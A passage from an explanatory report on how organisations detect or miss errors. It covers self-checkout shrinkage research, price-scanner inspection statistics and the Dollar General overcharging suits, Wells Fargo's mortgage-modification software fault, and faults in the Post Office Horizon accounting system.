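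The five retailers' customers may also have been more accurate. If staff checked five random items perfectly and found errors in 2.88% of baskets, about 0.6% of items were wrong, a third of the rate at the grocer with full audits. Even at that rate, a quarter of 50-item baskets would have contained an error. But the retailers' software looked for signs of risk, such as cancelled items or a history of failed audits, when choosing which customers to check. That should have raised the partial audits' error rate above the rate for a random sample, which makes the gap harder to explain.

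ECR Retail Loss calls partial audits "highly unreliable" in its summary of *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018). They are a poor measure of how many baskets contain errors, because the result depends heavily on how many items staff check. Retailers could have got a much better estimate from the same work by choosing some of the customers at random, recording how many items staff checked, and dividing the number of wrong items by the number checked.

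Full audits became more common later. Beck's next survey, ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), covered 93 retailers. Of those using or trialling scan-as-you-shop, 69% had deployed partial audits and 62% had deployed full audits of selected customers. Only random full audits show how often customers in general make errors, though full audits of suspicious customers can recover goods.

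### Why retailers thought fixed machines were harmless

Retailers had some evidence that fixed machines caused no extra loss. An earlier study, ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout*, concluded from limited case studies that the machines had "little or no impact" on shrinkage. At one retailer, cashiers were three times as likely to miss an item as customers scanning for themselves. The researchers also surveyed 955 self-checkout supervisors, most of whom had never caught anybody using the machines to steal.

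The supervisors' answers were the weakest evidence. A supervisor who has never caught a thief may work where few customers steal, or may be missing the thefts, because someone helping a customer at one machine can't see what is happening at the next five.

Retailers also had an early warning. Beck and his Leicester colleague Matt Hopkins analysed nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015. Self-checkout raised the rate of loss by 122%, to an average of 3.9% of turnover, according to ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity*. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the study with public money, according to ECR Retail Loss' *Mobile Self Scanning Technologies*. The study was mainly about scanning by phone, so a retailer with only fixed machines could assume that the result did not apply.

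Beck's 2018 figures were harder to dismiss. At one grocer, shrinkage was 0.39% of sales in shops without fixed self-checkout machines and 0.52% in shops with them. At another, it was 0.67% without them and 1.27% with them. At a non-grocery retailer, which had at most four machines per shop and watched them closely, shrinkage was only 8% higher in shops with the machines. Beck could not check that the shops were otherwise alike, and retailers may have put the machines in busy shops that already lost more.

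Video gave more direct evidence. One company used software and human reviewers to spot items that crossed the till without registering, and another had observers watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 shops for a week. Missed scans came to an estimated 0.44% of the value of €72 billion in self-checkout sales at the two companies. This method can't catch customers who enter grapes as carrots or who leave without paying.

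Beck estimated that, overall, each 1% of transactions going through fixed machines adds 0.01 percentage points to a shop's shrinkage. A grocer with half its transactions on the machines would lose an extra 0.5% of sales, on top of an industry average of 0.67%, so its shrinkage would rise by about 75%. The estimate is partly a judgement, based on the interviews and Beck's own experience as well as the data. It also leaves out the wages the machines save.

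### Switching off the alarm

Most fixed machines came with an alarm. A scale under the bagging area weighs each item, and the machine compares the weight with what the scanned product should weigh. If the two don't match, the machine alerts a supervisor. The alarm produces many false positives, since a customer can set it off by resting a handbag on the scale.

Three of Beck's 13 retailers had switched the weight checks off, mainly because the alerts frustrated customers. A manager at one of them fully expected losses to rise and thought the change was worth it. Others kept the checks but turned them off at peak times. One retailer made the machines ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, and reported that customers were happier and that shrinkage did not rise much.

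Only one grocer could supply figures for shops with and without the weight checks. Shrinkage was 0.62% of sales in 1,838 shops with no self-checkout, 1.0% in 740 shops whose machines weighed the shopping, and 1.63% in 32 shops whose machines did not. The last group is small and may have been unusual in other ways. In the 2022 survey, though, retailers rated weight checks the most effective control on fixed machines, and 71% of grocers used them. The ratings were opinions, and many respondents declined to choose.

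The managers who switched off the alarm were responding to the problems they could see. Each false alert annoyed a customer and lengthened the queue within seconds, while each missed item turned up months later in a stock count, with nothing to connect it to the alarm. Switching off the scales also removed a source of data on how often items went unscanned. Both companies in the video study had switched theirs off, and they had to pay for cameras and observers to find out what they were losing.

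Ignoring the first mismatch was probably a sensible compromise for retail managers. But a retailer can't tell whether the compromise was right unless it measures losses before and after the change, and few did.

### The position in 2026

The most recent large study is Hopkins's *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, which ECR Retail Loss also commissioned. It covers 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Neerman (2026) reports in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* that self-checkout now handles 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales in shops that have it, because customers buying a lot still tend to use a cashier.

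Losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after a shop introduced self-checkout, according to the University of Leicester. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026) traces that figure to eight grocers and 1,300 test shops, so the figure does not represent all 39 retailers. Everseen sells software that detects missed scans, and it gave a grant towards Beck's 2022 survey. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reports that losses were 33% higher in shops with self-checkout than in shops without. The 22% figure is better evidence of the machines' effect because it compares shops before and after the change, although other changes during the year may also have affected losses.

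Missed scans occurred in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and cost €2.50 each on average, or €25 to €120 per 1,000 transactions. Customers chose the wrong product in about 0.2% of transactions, which cost €1.50 each time. Walkaways were much rarer but cost €88 each, about as much as 35 missed scans. Most missed-scan technology is not built to catch walkaways (Convenience Store, 2026), because the customer has scanned everything.

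Retailers' estimates of how much of the loss is theft ranged from 6% to 80%. Shops differ, but a range that wide suggests that many are guessing. A camera can show that a customer didn't scan an item, but usually not whether it was deliberate. In Beck's 2022 survey, the average estimate for fixed machines was 43%, and only 32% of respondents had done any research to support theirs. The Grocer nevertheless describes the 22% increase as a loss "through theft", while Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told the same magazine that ordinary customers' mistakes cause most self-checkout loss. He may be right, but the retailers' estimates aren't good enough evidence to confirm it.

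With on-screen prompts, stores don't have to judge whether a customer missed a scan on purpose. When the system detects a possible missed scan, it prompts the customer to check or rescan the item, and in more than 80% of cases the customer corrects the error. The prompt reminds forgetful customers and shows thieves that they are being monitored, without accusing anyone. It also takes less staff time than an alarm that calls a supervisor.

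The 80% correction rate applies only when a prompt appears. If the software notices half of all missed scans, customers will correct about 40% of the total. The effect on total losses is smaller still: the University of Leicester puts the reduction from missed-scan technology at 9%. Displays that show customers live video of themselves reduced losses by 12%, and one retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates.

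The study also found that total losses are no higher than in 2018, which Convenience Store presents as a sign that the industry is learning to manage self-checkout. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have risen as a share of all shop sales. The two findings are compatible. Everseen quotes a 2024 estimate from the study that 0.46% of self-checkout sales are lost, close to the 0.44% that Beck reported. But the machines handled 27% of sales at Beck's two video-study companies, compared with 41% in the 2026 study. Multiplying the loss rate by the share of sales puts self-checkout losses at 0.12% of all sales in the earlier period and 0.19% in the later one.

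That comparison is rough, because the retailers differ and the 0.44% covered only missed scans. If it is about right, shops were losing at least as large a share of self-checkout sales as before, and other losses must have fallen for the total to stay level. Better control of self-checkout may have helped stop the loss rate from rising, but the figures don't show that it brought the rate down.

### Why the owner took so long to measure its own loss

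Banks that could pass the cost of phantom withdrawals to their customers had little reason to investigate them. Retailers paid for self-checkout losses themselves but still took years to find out how large they were. Some large multinationals agreed to join Beck's 2018 study, then withdrew because they discovered they had no useful data on the effect of their thousands of machines. In 2022, only about a third of the retailers surveyed had researched what share of their unexplained losses came from self-checkout. Those retailers put the share at 23% on average, compared with 20% for all respondents. The 2026 report still called for more rigorous measurement, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026).

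Part of the reason is that nobody outside the company complained, because the error that retailers most needed to know about was in the customer's favour. Stock counts eventually showed the loss but not its cause. Finding the cause meant paying people to watch video or rescan whole trolleys, which is expensive and annoys honest customers.

The savings and the losses also fell to different departments within the company. The department that introduced the machines got credit for lower wage costs and shorter queues, while the loss-prevention department had to answer for the shrinkage. One of Beck's interviewees said that, because nobody had truly measured the loss, it was "one of those numbers that the Operations Team could dismiss or refute". Another described a development team that would not believe data showing higher losses and blamed other causes, which stock counts, the main evidence,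 could not rule out.

Retailers might also have thought that the answer would make no difference. A machine is still worth having if it saves more in wages than it loses in groceries, and none of Beck's estimates rule that out. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, told Babson Thought & Action that he doubted retailers had done this calculation carefully. He suspected they had assumed the machines would pay for themselves because shops would need fewer staff. Even if that assumption was correct overall, a retailer could not use it to decide which shops should have the machines, how many to install, or whether to leave the scales on.

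Some chains have since cut back on self-checkout. Dollar General removed it from 12,000 shops in 2024, and Target limited it to ten items around the same time, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). In a 2026 survey of 340 retailers, 36% planned to invest in the technology, down seven percentage points from a year earlier.

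## Billing errors: shop price scanners and mortgage calculations

A shop till can overcharge a customer for an item that scans perfectly. In the United States, government inspectors have compared till prices with shelf prices for decades. They have found many errors, but the errors often continued afterwards. By contrast, Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, relied mainly on its own checks of the software that helped decide which struggling borrowers it would assist. That software contributed to wrongful refusals for about eight years.

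### How a till charges the wrong price

The barcode on a tin of coffee identifies the product but doesn't contain its price. The till looks up the price in the shop's database, and an employee usually has to change the shelf label separately, by hand. If the price in the database rises from $4.50 to $5 on Monday and nobody replaces the label until Thursday, everyone who buys the coffee in between pays 50 cents more than the price on the label. The scanner and the database are both working, so neither produces an error message.

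The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says a typical food, drug or discount shop may stock 40,000 items and change hundreds of prices a week. Scanners probably still made tills more accurate. The FTC's *Price Check II* (1998) cites a 1963 book which found that cashiers who typed in prices got 4% to 16% of them wrong. But scanners also let shops stop putting a price on every item, which saved labour and left customers with nothing to check the receipt against once they got home.

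### The inspection

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, sets out the standard American inspection in its *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026). The procedure is part of NIST's Handbook 130, a collection of model rules for state and local weights and measures officials. More than 500 retailers, consumer representatives and officials helped to develop the procedure in the 1990s, and 42 states were using it by 1998.

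The inspector divides the shop into areas and takes every fifth, tenth or fifteenth item, working down shelf by shelf. They must not look for obvious mistakes, because that would make the sample unrepresentative. For each item they compare the price at the till with the lowest price on any label, sign or advertisement. Undercharges count as errors too, unless the shop can show that they were intentional.

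To pass, a shop must have at least 98% of the sampled prices right. In a larger shop, the inspector can either check 100 items at once and allow two errors, or start with 50. After the first 50, the shop passes with at most one error and fails with three or more. If there are two, the inspector checks another 50 items, and the shop fails if there is any further error.

The procedure recommends that inspectors contact the manager first, and staff may take part. Inspectors don't disclose the dates of repeat inspections, and they can make test purchases, in which they shop like any customer and identify themselves after paying. Some states are stricter. North Carolina's routine inspections are unannounced, according to WSOC-TV's *Stores fined for price-scanner errors across NC*. A week's warning would make a difference, but a few minutes' warning probably doesn't make much, because nobody can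 check thousands of labels in that time.

Suppose that 4% of a shop's prices are wrong, twice the share that the standard tolerates. If the inspector picks 100 items at random, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is

C(100, *k*) × 0.04^*k* × 0.96^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 100. This gives 1.7% for no errors, 7.0% for one and 14.5% for two. The shop therefore passes about 23% of the time. The same calculation for other error rates, and for the two-stage test, gives these results:

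| Share of prices wrong | Chance of passing the 100-item test | Chance of passing the two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% |
| 2% | 68% | 80% |
| 4% | 23% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3% |

The two-stage test saves time, but it nearly doubles the chance that a shop with 4% of its prices wrong will pass. The test for small shops, with three or fewer tills, is also more lenient, because it uses 50 items and allows one error. A small shop with 4% of its prices wrong passes 40% of the time if the inspector checks all 50 items at once, and 50% of the time if they check 25 first. All of these tests are good at catching terrible shops but poor at separating mediocre shops from good ones. NIST warns against using such small samples to estimate a shop's overall accuracy.

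Failing an inspection rarely leads straight to a fine. Under NIST's model rules, which states can change, a shop on the normal inspection schedule gets a notice after the first failure, a warning after the second, and a fine or prosecution only after the third. Only overcharges count towards a fine. If half of the 4% shop's errors are overcharges, it has a 77% chance of failing each of the first two 100-item tests and a 32% chance of showing more than two overcharges in the third. The chance that three visits end in a fine is therefore 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.32, or about 19%. (Officials can act sooner if an error is large or if they confirm a customer's complaint.)

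### What the federal studies found

The FTC, NIST and state officials used this procedure, or a late draft of it, in two large studies.

| | 1996 study | 1998 study |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 294 | 1,033 |
| Items checked | 17,928 | 107,096 |
| Items with the wrong price | 4.82% | 3.35% |
| Overcharges | 2.24% | 1.70% |
| Undercharges | 2.58% | 1.65% |
| Inspections passed | 45% | 71% |

Prices may have become more accurate after the publicity around the first study, but the comparison between the two studies is weak. Neither used a random sample of American shops, the first covered only seven states, and the two chose items differently. The 1998 pass rate also leaves out 107 inspections in which the inspector found two errors in about 50 items and did not check the second 50. Counting all of these as failures lowers the rate to 67%, and counting them all as passes raises it to 73%, so the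 omission can't explain the rise from 45%.

Errors remained common in later data from Washington state. Coupons in the News (2014) describes a study in the *Journal of Retailing* that covered nearly a quarter of a million items there over 15 years. It found that 4.08% of prices were wrong, with 1.75% too high and 2.33% too low.

In 1996 the FTC thought carelessness was a more likely cause of pricing errors than dishonesty, given how many prices a shop has to change each week. The 1998 study shows that careless errors can still favour the shop. Inspectors found overcharges on 2.28% of sale items and 1.22% of other items, and nearly two-thirds of the errors on sale items were overcharges. Customers pay too much if a shop advertises a discount but forgets to enter it in the computer, or if the sale ends and nobody takes down the sign. Wrong computer prices caused 32% of the overcharges on sale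 items, and problems with signs caused 30%.

In food shops, 1.36% of items scanned at too high a price, by an average of 66 cents. If a customer picks 20 items at random, the chance of at least one overcharge is 1 − 0.9864^20, or about 24%. So people were probably overcharged every few trips, usually by less than a dollar. They had to remember the shelf price to notice the error, and hold up the queue or return to the shop to get the money back. The FTC acknowledged that this is often not worth a customer's time.

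According to the FTC's announcement of the 1996 results, Michigan law required shops to pay an overcharged customer ten times the difference, up to $5. A customer who spotted a 66-cent error could collect $5. A rule like this gives shoppers a reason to check prices, and there are many more shoppers than inspectors.

### Dollar stores

The FTC (2026) and 20 states sued Dollar General, a discount chain, on 26 October 2026, alleging that it routinely charged more at the till than it advertised. By 25 November, Georgia had joined the FTC and 29 other states, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia joins lawsuit alleging Dollar General overcharged shoppers* (2026). The company has more than 21,000 shops. Backus (2026), in *Map of states suing Dollar General alleging 'deceptive pricing practices'*, reports the complaint's claim that households earning $35,000 or less provide 60% of its revenue.

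The company denies that it wilfully disregarded customers' needs. It says it aims for 100% accuracy, but that discrepancies occasionally occur and it expects staff to correct them. It also called the FTC's settlement demand far out of proportion to any realistic estimate of the overcharges. No court has ruled on the allegations, but several states had already published inspection results.

- In Missouri, 92 of 147 Dollar General shops failed, and the average overcharge was $2.71, according to Missouri Attorney General's *Petition for Injunction, Restitution, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023).
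- In Pennsylvania, the chain's shops failed more than 40% of inspections between 2019 and 2023, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General* (2025).
- In Colorado, the chain's shops failed three of five inspections in 2023, according to the Colorado Attorney General.

These are bad results, but a failure rate is hard to interpret on its own because officials tend to return to shops that have failed before or drawn complaints, which raises the rate. Marc Dann, a former Ohio attorney general whose law firm is suing Dollar General, found failure rates of 20% to 25% in public inspection records. In the 1998 study, shops of all kinds failed 29% of inspections. That figure is too old to be a fair benchmark, but Dann's range doesn't by itself show that Dollar General is worse than other retailers. The Missouri and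 Pennsylvania figures are stronger evidence that it is.

The largest recent count comes from a 2025 *Guardian* investigation, which found more than 4,300 failed inspections of Dollar General shops in 23 states between January 2022 and late 2025 (Arshad, 2026, *FTC and 20 states sue Dollar General*). At one shop in Hamilton, Ohio, 76% of the prices checked were wrong. The *Guardian* concluded that the overcharges often came from minimal staffing, which leaves too few people to keep thousands of paper labels up to date.

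Other retailers have the same problem. The rival chain Family Dollar repeatedly failed scanner inspections in Arizona, according to the state's Attorney General. North Carolina fined ten shops in 2025, including branches of Staples and Circle K. In October 2026 it fined two more near Charlotte, one with a 17% error rate, as WSOC-TV's *2 Charlotte-area stores fined for overcharging customers* (2026) reports.

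Customers noticed some of the errors. According to the federal lawsuit, Dollar General received nearly 30,000 complaints about price discrepancies between 2019 and March 2026, or about one per shop every five years. Many more customers must have had the cashier correct the price, or said nothing. A manager who saw only the complaints about their own shop could reasonably have thought it had no problem, but staff at head office, who could add up the complaints from every shop, would have found that much harder to believe.

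### Why the fines changed so little

Dollar General paid about $6 million in penalties in seven settlements with six states between 2019 and 2026, according to the FTC's complaint. That is less than $300 for each of its 21,000 shops. Pennsylvania alone gives a fairer comparison, since the chain settled there for $1.55 million and has more than 900 shops in the state. The penalty was therefore at most about $1,700 per shop, or $340 for each of the five years of failed inspections. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, $340 would pay for about 23 hours of work a year, or less than half an hour a week. If keeping the labels right takes more time than that, paying the penalty is cheaper.

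Events after some of the penalties fit this arithmetic. Some of the same shops kept failing inspections after Ohio sued in November 2022, according to the Ohio Attorney General. One county auditor made certain shops put stickers on their tills to warn customers about possible overcharges. In Wisconsin, the chain's shops still had a 31% failure rate two years after it agreed to pay the state about $850,000, Arshad reports. The settlement clearly didn't fix the problem, though it may have had some effect, since there is no earlier rate for comparison.

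KTVU's *Dollar General $8.5M settlement* (2026) reports that Dollar General also agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a class action, while denying wrongdoing. Its shares fell about 4% after the FTC sued, which probably worried senior managers more than any of the state fines. But a shop manager choosing between restocking shelves and changing labels may never feel that pressure.

Some settlements therefore specify what the company must do. Pennsylvania required Dollar General to audit its prices and correct errors within 24 hours. Family Dollar agreed to have at least two people check the price whenever it creates a label, and to give employees enough time to replace labels, according to Supermarket News. The promise of staff time matters most if understaffing causes the errors, because an audit finds more labels to replace without giving employees time to replace them.

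A shop could also remove the mismatch by using electronic shelf labels that take their prices from the same database as the till, which the FTC was already suggesting in 1996. If someone enters the wrong price, the label and the till will both be wrong, but customers will see the price they will be charged before deciding to buy. An advertisement could still show a different price.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage software

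A loan modification changes a mortgage, for instance by cutting the interest rate or allowing longer to repay, so that a borrower who has fallen behind can afford the payments and keep the home. Wells Fargo used software to help decide who qualified under several government-backed programmes. The calculation included lawyers' fees for foreclosure, the process of repossessing a home. The software miscalculated those fees, so some borrowers who qualified appeared ineligible.

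Wells Fargo disclosed the error in its quarterly report to investors in August 2018. The bank had refused a mortgage modification, or failed to offer one, to about 625 customers who qualified, and about 400 of them had lost their homes to foreclosure. It said it had corrected the error in October 2015, nearly three years before the disclosure. It set aside $8 million for compensation, an average of about $12,800 per customer.

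In its next quarterly report, in November 2018, the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, after a wider review found related errors in the maximum lawyers' fees allowed on some accounts. The affected period now ran from March 2010 to April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. The first review had missed about 245 people, more than a quarter of the new total, even though the bank already knew what kind of error to look for.

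The bank's error did not necessarily cause all 545 foreclosures, since some borrowers would have fallen behind again on easier terms and lost their homes anyway. But because the borrowers never got those terms, nobody can now say which households would have kept up.

Borrowers sued after the disclosure. In 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Wells Fargo $250 million over weaknesses in how it handled struggling mortgage borrowers. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. Most of that case concerned car loans and bank accounts, and just under $200 million of the compensation went to mortgage customers. The Bureau found that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of mortgage modifications over at least seven years, and had known about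 the problem for years before dealing with it. The Bureau's count is much higher than 870, possibly because it included denials with other causes.

By June 2025, regulators had ended most of their orders against the bank. That month, the Federal Reserve lifted a limit on the bank's growth that had been in place since 2018.

### Why testing can miss an error like this

The bank did not explain in its two disclosures why its testing had missed the error, but a simplified example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a lender modifies a loan only if the new monthly payment, at 2% interest over 40 years, would be $610 or less. A borrower who owes $200,000 would pay $606 and should qualify. If the software adds $4,000 in legal fees that the borrower doesn't owe, the payment comes to $618 and the software rejects the application.

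The highest debt that meets the $610 limit is about $201,400. The false fee therefore changes the decision only for borrowers who really owe between about $197,400 and $201,400. Borrowers who owe less still qualify, and those who owe more would have failed even without the fee. If a tester tries debts of $150,000 and $250,000, the faulty software will make the correct decision both times.

A small random audit could easily have missed this error, as it could the double charge on the water bills, because 870 wrong decisions in about eight years is only about nine a month. An auditor who did pick one of those cases would have reached the same wrong answer if they recalculated it with the same faulty fees.

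### What a customer could check

Borrowers could lose their homes, so they had a far stronger reason to complain than shoppers, who stood to recover 66 cents. But shoppers could spot an error by comparing the receipt with a label a few metres away, without knowing anything about the shop's software. To catch the bank's error, a borrower would have needed the fee that the software used, the fee that the rules allowed, and the formula that combined the fee with the other figures. A refusal was also believable, because people who have missed mortgage payments expect banks to turn them down. Even a borrower who suspected a mistake had no obvious way to learn that it had affected hundreds of others.

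An outside inspector could have done better. A price inspector doesn't need to understand how the till works, because the label gives the correct price. For a mortgage, someone first has to calculate the right answer separately, from the programme's rules and the lawyers' actual bills. The inspector could then test the software on invented borrowers, many of them close to the limit, where a small error changes the decision.

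Checking the fee as well as the decision would be simpler still. In the example, every borrower's file contains the extra $4,000, even if the software correctly accepted them, so an auditor who compared the fee with the lawyer's bill could have found the error in the first file they opened.

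## The Post Office Horizon system: branch shortfalls that the software created

Unlike Wells Fargo's borrowers, the self-employed subpostmasters who run most British post offices could often tell when their software had made a mistake. They counted the cash in their branch and found less than Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had calculated. But they could not show why, and the Post Office usually concluded that they had lost or stolen the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Society Gazette.

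### What Horizon did

Horizon grew out of a plan to pay welfare benefits by card. The computer company ICL, later renamed Fujitsu Services, won the contract in 1996. After the plan collapsed in 1999, the Post Office and ICL used the work to automate branches, where subpostmasters had kept their accounts on paper. This history comes from the *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), which the High Court judge Peter Fraser wrote for the case that exposed Horizon's faults. The first version, now called Legacy Horizon, began reaching branches in late 1999, and Horizon Online replaced it in 2010.

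Horizon was both a till and an accounting system. It recorded what each branch sold, paid out and received, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. It handled about six million transactions a day, but most of the arithmetic was simple addition.

Like most accounting systems, Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places. If a customer pays £8.40 for a book of stamps, the branch's cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by £8.40, so the total stays the same. If the software records only one of those changes, the total will be wrong, and a routine check can find the error from the records alone.

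That check doesn't catch a complete transaction that the software records twice. Suppose a van delivers £8,000 in cash and the software records the delivery twice. The accounts now show £16,000 in cash and £16,000 in deliveries, so they balance. The only way to find the error is to compare the accounts with something outside them, such as the cash in the drawer or the depot's record of what it sent. A subpostmaster who counts the drawer will find £8,000 less than the accounts show, just as if somebody had stolen £8,000.

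### Who had to make good a shortfall

Branches closed their accounts weekly at first, and monthly from 2005. Staff counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. A branch could not start the next accounting period until it had dealt with any difference.

For most of Horizon's history, the standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses caused by their assistants. Read literally, this does not cover a shortfall that nobody can explain or one that exists only in the software, but the Post Office demanded repayment anyway. Subpostmasters could put in their own money, ask to repay over time, or call a helpline, but they could not record in Horizon that they disputed the figure. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have so that they could open the next day. That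 exposed them to prosecution for false accounting, even if the original shortfall was not real.

When Fujitsu found that its software had caused an error, it normally sent a report to the Post Office, which could then issue a correction to the branch. The subpostmaster bore the loss until the Post Office issued one, and had no control over whether it did.

### Callendar Square: one transfer counted twice

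The most detailed account of the faults is Fujitsu's *The BED Report (29 BED as Identified by Fraser J)* (2021), where BED stands for bugs, errors and defects. It covers the 29 faults, or groups of faults, that Fraser had listed in 2019. The Post Office asked for the information as part of an audit. Fujitsu was describing its own product and conduct after a damaging judgment, so it had an interest in making both look good.

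One of the longest-lasting faults is named after Callendar Square, a branch in Falkirk. Branches often kept separate records for different tills, and when staff moved cash between tills, they recorded a transfer out of one and into the other. The fault was in Riposte, the software that passed messages between a branch's counters and the data centre, and it could stop one counter from sharing its entries with the rest.

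Suppose a clerk moves £5,000 and records its arrival at counter 1, which has this problem. Counter 2 still shows the money as waiting, so the clerk records its arrival again there. Once somebody restarts counter 1, both entries appear. The accounts now show £5,000 going out and £10,000 coming in, and the branch is £5,000 short.

A subpostmaster reported an error message from this fault in 2000. For the next five years, Fujitsu managed the consequences. It advised branches to restart the counter, and an automatic nightly report listed transfers in that had no matching transfer out. Fujitsu's staff checked the report every morning and told the Post Office about any errors. This reconciliation could work because the duplicate entry had only one side.

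In August 2005, when Horizon moved from weekly to monthly accounts, Fujitsu's systems stopped producing this report and another that also showed the mismatches, but the fault remained. The subpostmaster at Callendar Square reported the problem in September, and Fujitsu installed a fix from Riposte's supplier in February and March 2006. For about six months, Horizon could still create these shortfalls but no longer ran the nightly checks that had caught them. Fujitsu suggests the Post Office might have been able to detect the duplicates in its own finance system, which Fujitsu could not see.

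Both sides in the court case agreed that the fault occurred from 2000 to 2006. The judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) concludes that its effects continued until 2010.

### The Suspense Account fault: old entries that came back

A suspense account holds a difference between the count and the books so that a branch can close its accounts for the month. In July 2011 a change to the way Horizon archived old data left in place some suspense account records from 2010, for sets of tills and stock that branches had since deleted. The old entries reappeared in the accounts for the same month in 2011 and 2012, and subpostmasters had to settle them each time. A branch that paid £300 to cover a shortage in 2010 could have paid a total of £900 by the end of 2012.

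This fault left clear traces. On the affected suspense reports, a month's opening balance differed from the previous month's closing balance, and two totals on the monthly statement did not match. But Fujitsu investigated only after a subpostmaster called the Post Office's helpline in February 2013. It then worked out how to identify the other affected branches, and in October it released a fix that would alert subpostmasters if the same thing happened again.

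Fujitsu found 14 branches where the old entries had affected suspense accounts. Five had lost money, seven had gained, and two had done both. Branches that gained had less reason to call the helpline, just as shoppers have less reason to report an item that a self-checkout failed to scan. Small losses may also have looked like ordinary counting mistakes, especially as they appeared only once a year.

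### Dalmellington: £24,000 that nobody had delivered

The third fault affected branches that supplied cash to an outreach branch, a smaller service run from the main one. In 2015 a user at Dalmellington, in Ayrshire, recorded £8,000 going to its outreach branch. Horizon had earlier logged the user out for inactivity. After the user logged back in and completed the transfer, the delivery screen stayed open and the Enter button still worked. The user pressed it three more times, and each press recorded another £8,000, leaving the outreach branch £24,000 short.

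Horizon printed a separate receipt for each entry, and the subpostmaster noticed and reported the discrepancy. The Post Office issued a correction for the full amount. Fujitsu investigated and found that the weakness had existed since the first release of Horizon Online in 2010. It also found 112 cases, at 88 branches, in which staff had recorded the same pouch of cash more than once.

Fujitsu initially linked only 47 of the 112 cases to the Dalmellington fault, and the Post Office or the branch had already corrected 43 of those, so 112 is not the number of subpostmasters who lost money. The remaining four cases were for a penny, £1, £2,500 and £25,000. The two larger ones were at branches that had no outreach service, and the Post Office told Fujitsu that neither branch had recorded a shortage or been in touch.

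The search still shows that the monitoring failed. By the end of January 2011 Fujitsu had fixed two other faults that let the same pouch be recorded twice, with 65 known cases between them, and had set up a report to look for repeats. The search does not explain why that report failed to expose the Dalmellington weakness. Staff could often see and reverse a duplicate themselves, so dozens of branches could correct the duplicates while the underlying fault remained for more than five years.

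Fujitsu could fix faults much faster. In April 2003 a subpostmaster tried to reverse an entry for £13,910, and Horizon doubled it to £27,820. A programmer's fix for an earlier fault had made the software add when it should have subtracted. The error was obvious, easy to reproduce and entirely within Fujitsu's code. Fujitsu had a correction in every branch by 2 June, less than six weeks after the call reporting it.

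### How the 29 faults came to light

Fujitsu's report has an entry headed "How it was spotted" for each fault. Sorting the 29 entries by who or what did the spotting gives these totals:

| How the fault came to light | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Branches only | 11 |
| Automatic monitoring only | 3 |
| The Post Office's central staff only | 1 |
| Testing only | 0 |
| A mixture | 14 |

Many of the 29 headings cover several problems. A fault counts under a single channel only if every problem under its heading was discovered through that channel. Searches that Fujitsu ran because of a branch's report do not count as a separate channel. One fault is counted as mixed because a helpdesk reported part of it and Fujitsu does not say who told the helpdesk.

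Branches helped to find 13 of the 14 faults in the mixture, and so 24 of the 29 overall. Automatic monitoring helped to find ten, and testing five. Monitoring mattered less to subpostmasters than its total suggests. Of the five faults that branches did not help to find, Fraser lists two as unable to affect branch accounts. Fujitsu judged that two others had no effect on branch accounts and that the fifth required only small corrections in four of 40 recorded incidents.

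In November 1999, for example, Horizon showed a false shortfall of £43,000 at one branch. An error had stopped the software from reading some of the branch's transactions, and it calculated the total from the rest without any warning. Fujitsu describes the missing warning as, in effect, the bug. The subpostmaster knew the figure was wrong but followed the normal procedure, which entered the false loss in the accounts. The branch manager and the Post Office later agreed to correct it by hand. Fujitsu identified the cause the following June, after three more months in which other branches had reported similar problems.

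The table probably understates what automatic monitoring achieved. Many of the 29 faults came from an expert witness looking for evidence on behalf of subpostmasters, who had little reason to sue over errors that monitoring caught overnight and the Post Office corrected. Some entries the expert cited were in fact records of routine checks catching failed transactions. The list also omits faults that nobody identified, such as one that caused a shortfall which a subpostmaster blamed on an assistant's miscount and paid.

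Fujitsu's interest in the report is less likely to have biased this count than the report's other claims. The company had a reason to blame users and play down the damage, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the share of faults that branches found, because it would have looked better if its own monitoring had found more of them.

In the entry on "phantom transactions", a subpostmaster in Old Isleworth, west London, complained in 2001 that items were appearing and disappearing on the screen without anyone touching it. He said he had already paid £1,500 for the resulting losses. Fujitsu replaced the equipment and cables, monitored the counters for interference and found nothing conclusive. It closed the case because nobody had proved phantom transactions "in circumstances which preclude user error". By that standard, Horizon's records counted as correct unless the subpostmaster could rule out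 his own error. Fraser classed the phantom transactions as a bug, but Fujitsu's 2021 report still attributes them to a lack of training and, in some cases, faulty equipment.

### What the courts did not hear

A fault could be well known inside Fujitsu while almost everyone it might affect was unaware of it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and told the Post Office which branches needed corrections, but for many of the faults Fujitsu has no record of whether the Post Office warned other subpostmasters. Subpostmasters who called for help could easily believe that they were the only ones with a problem.

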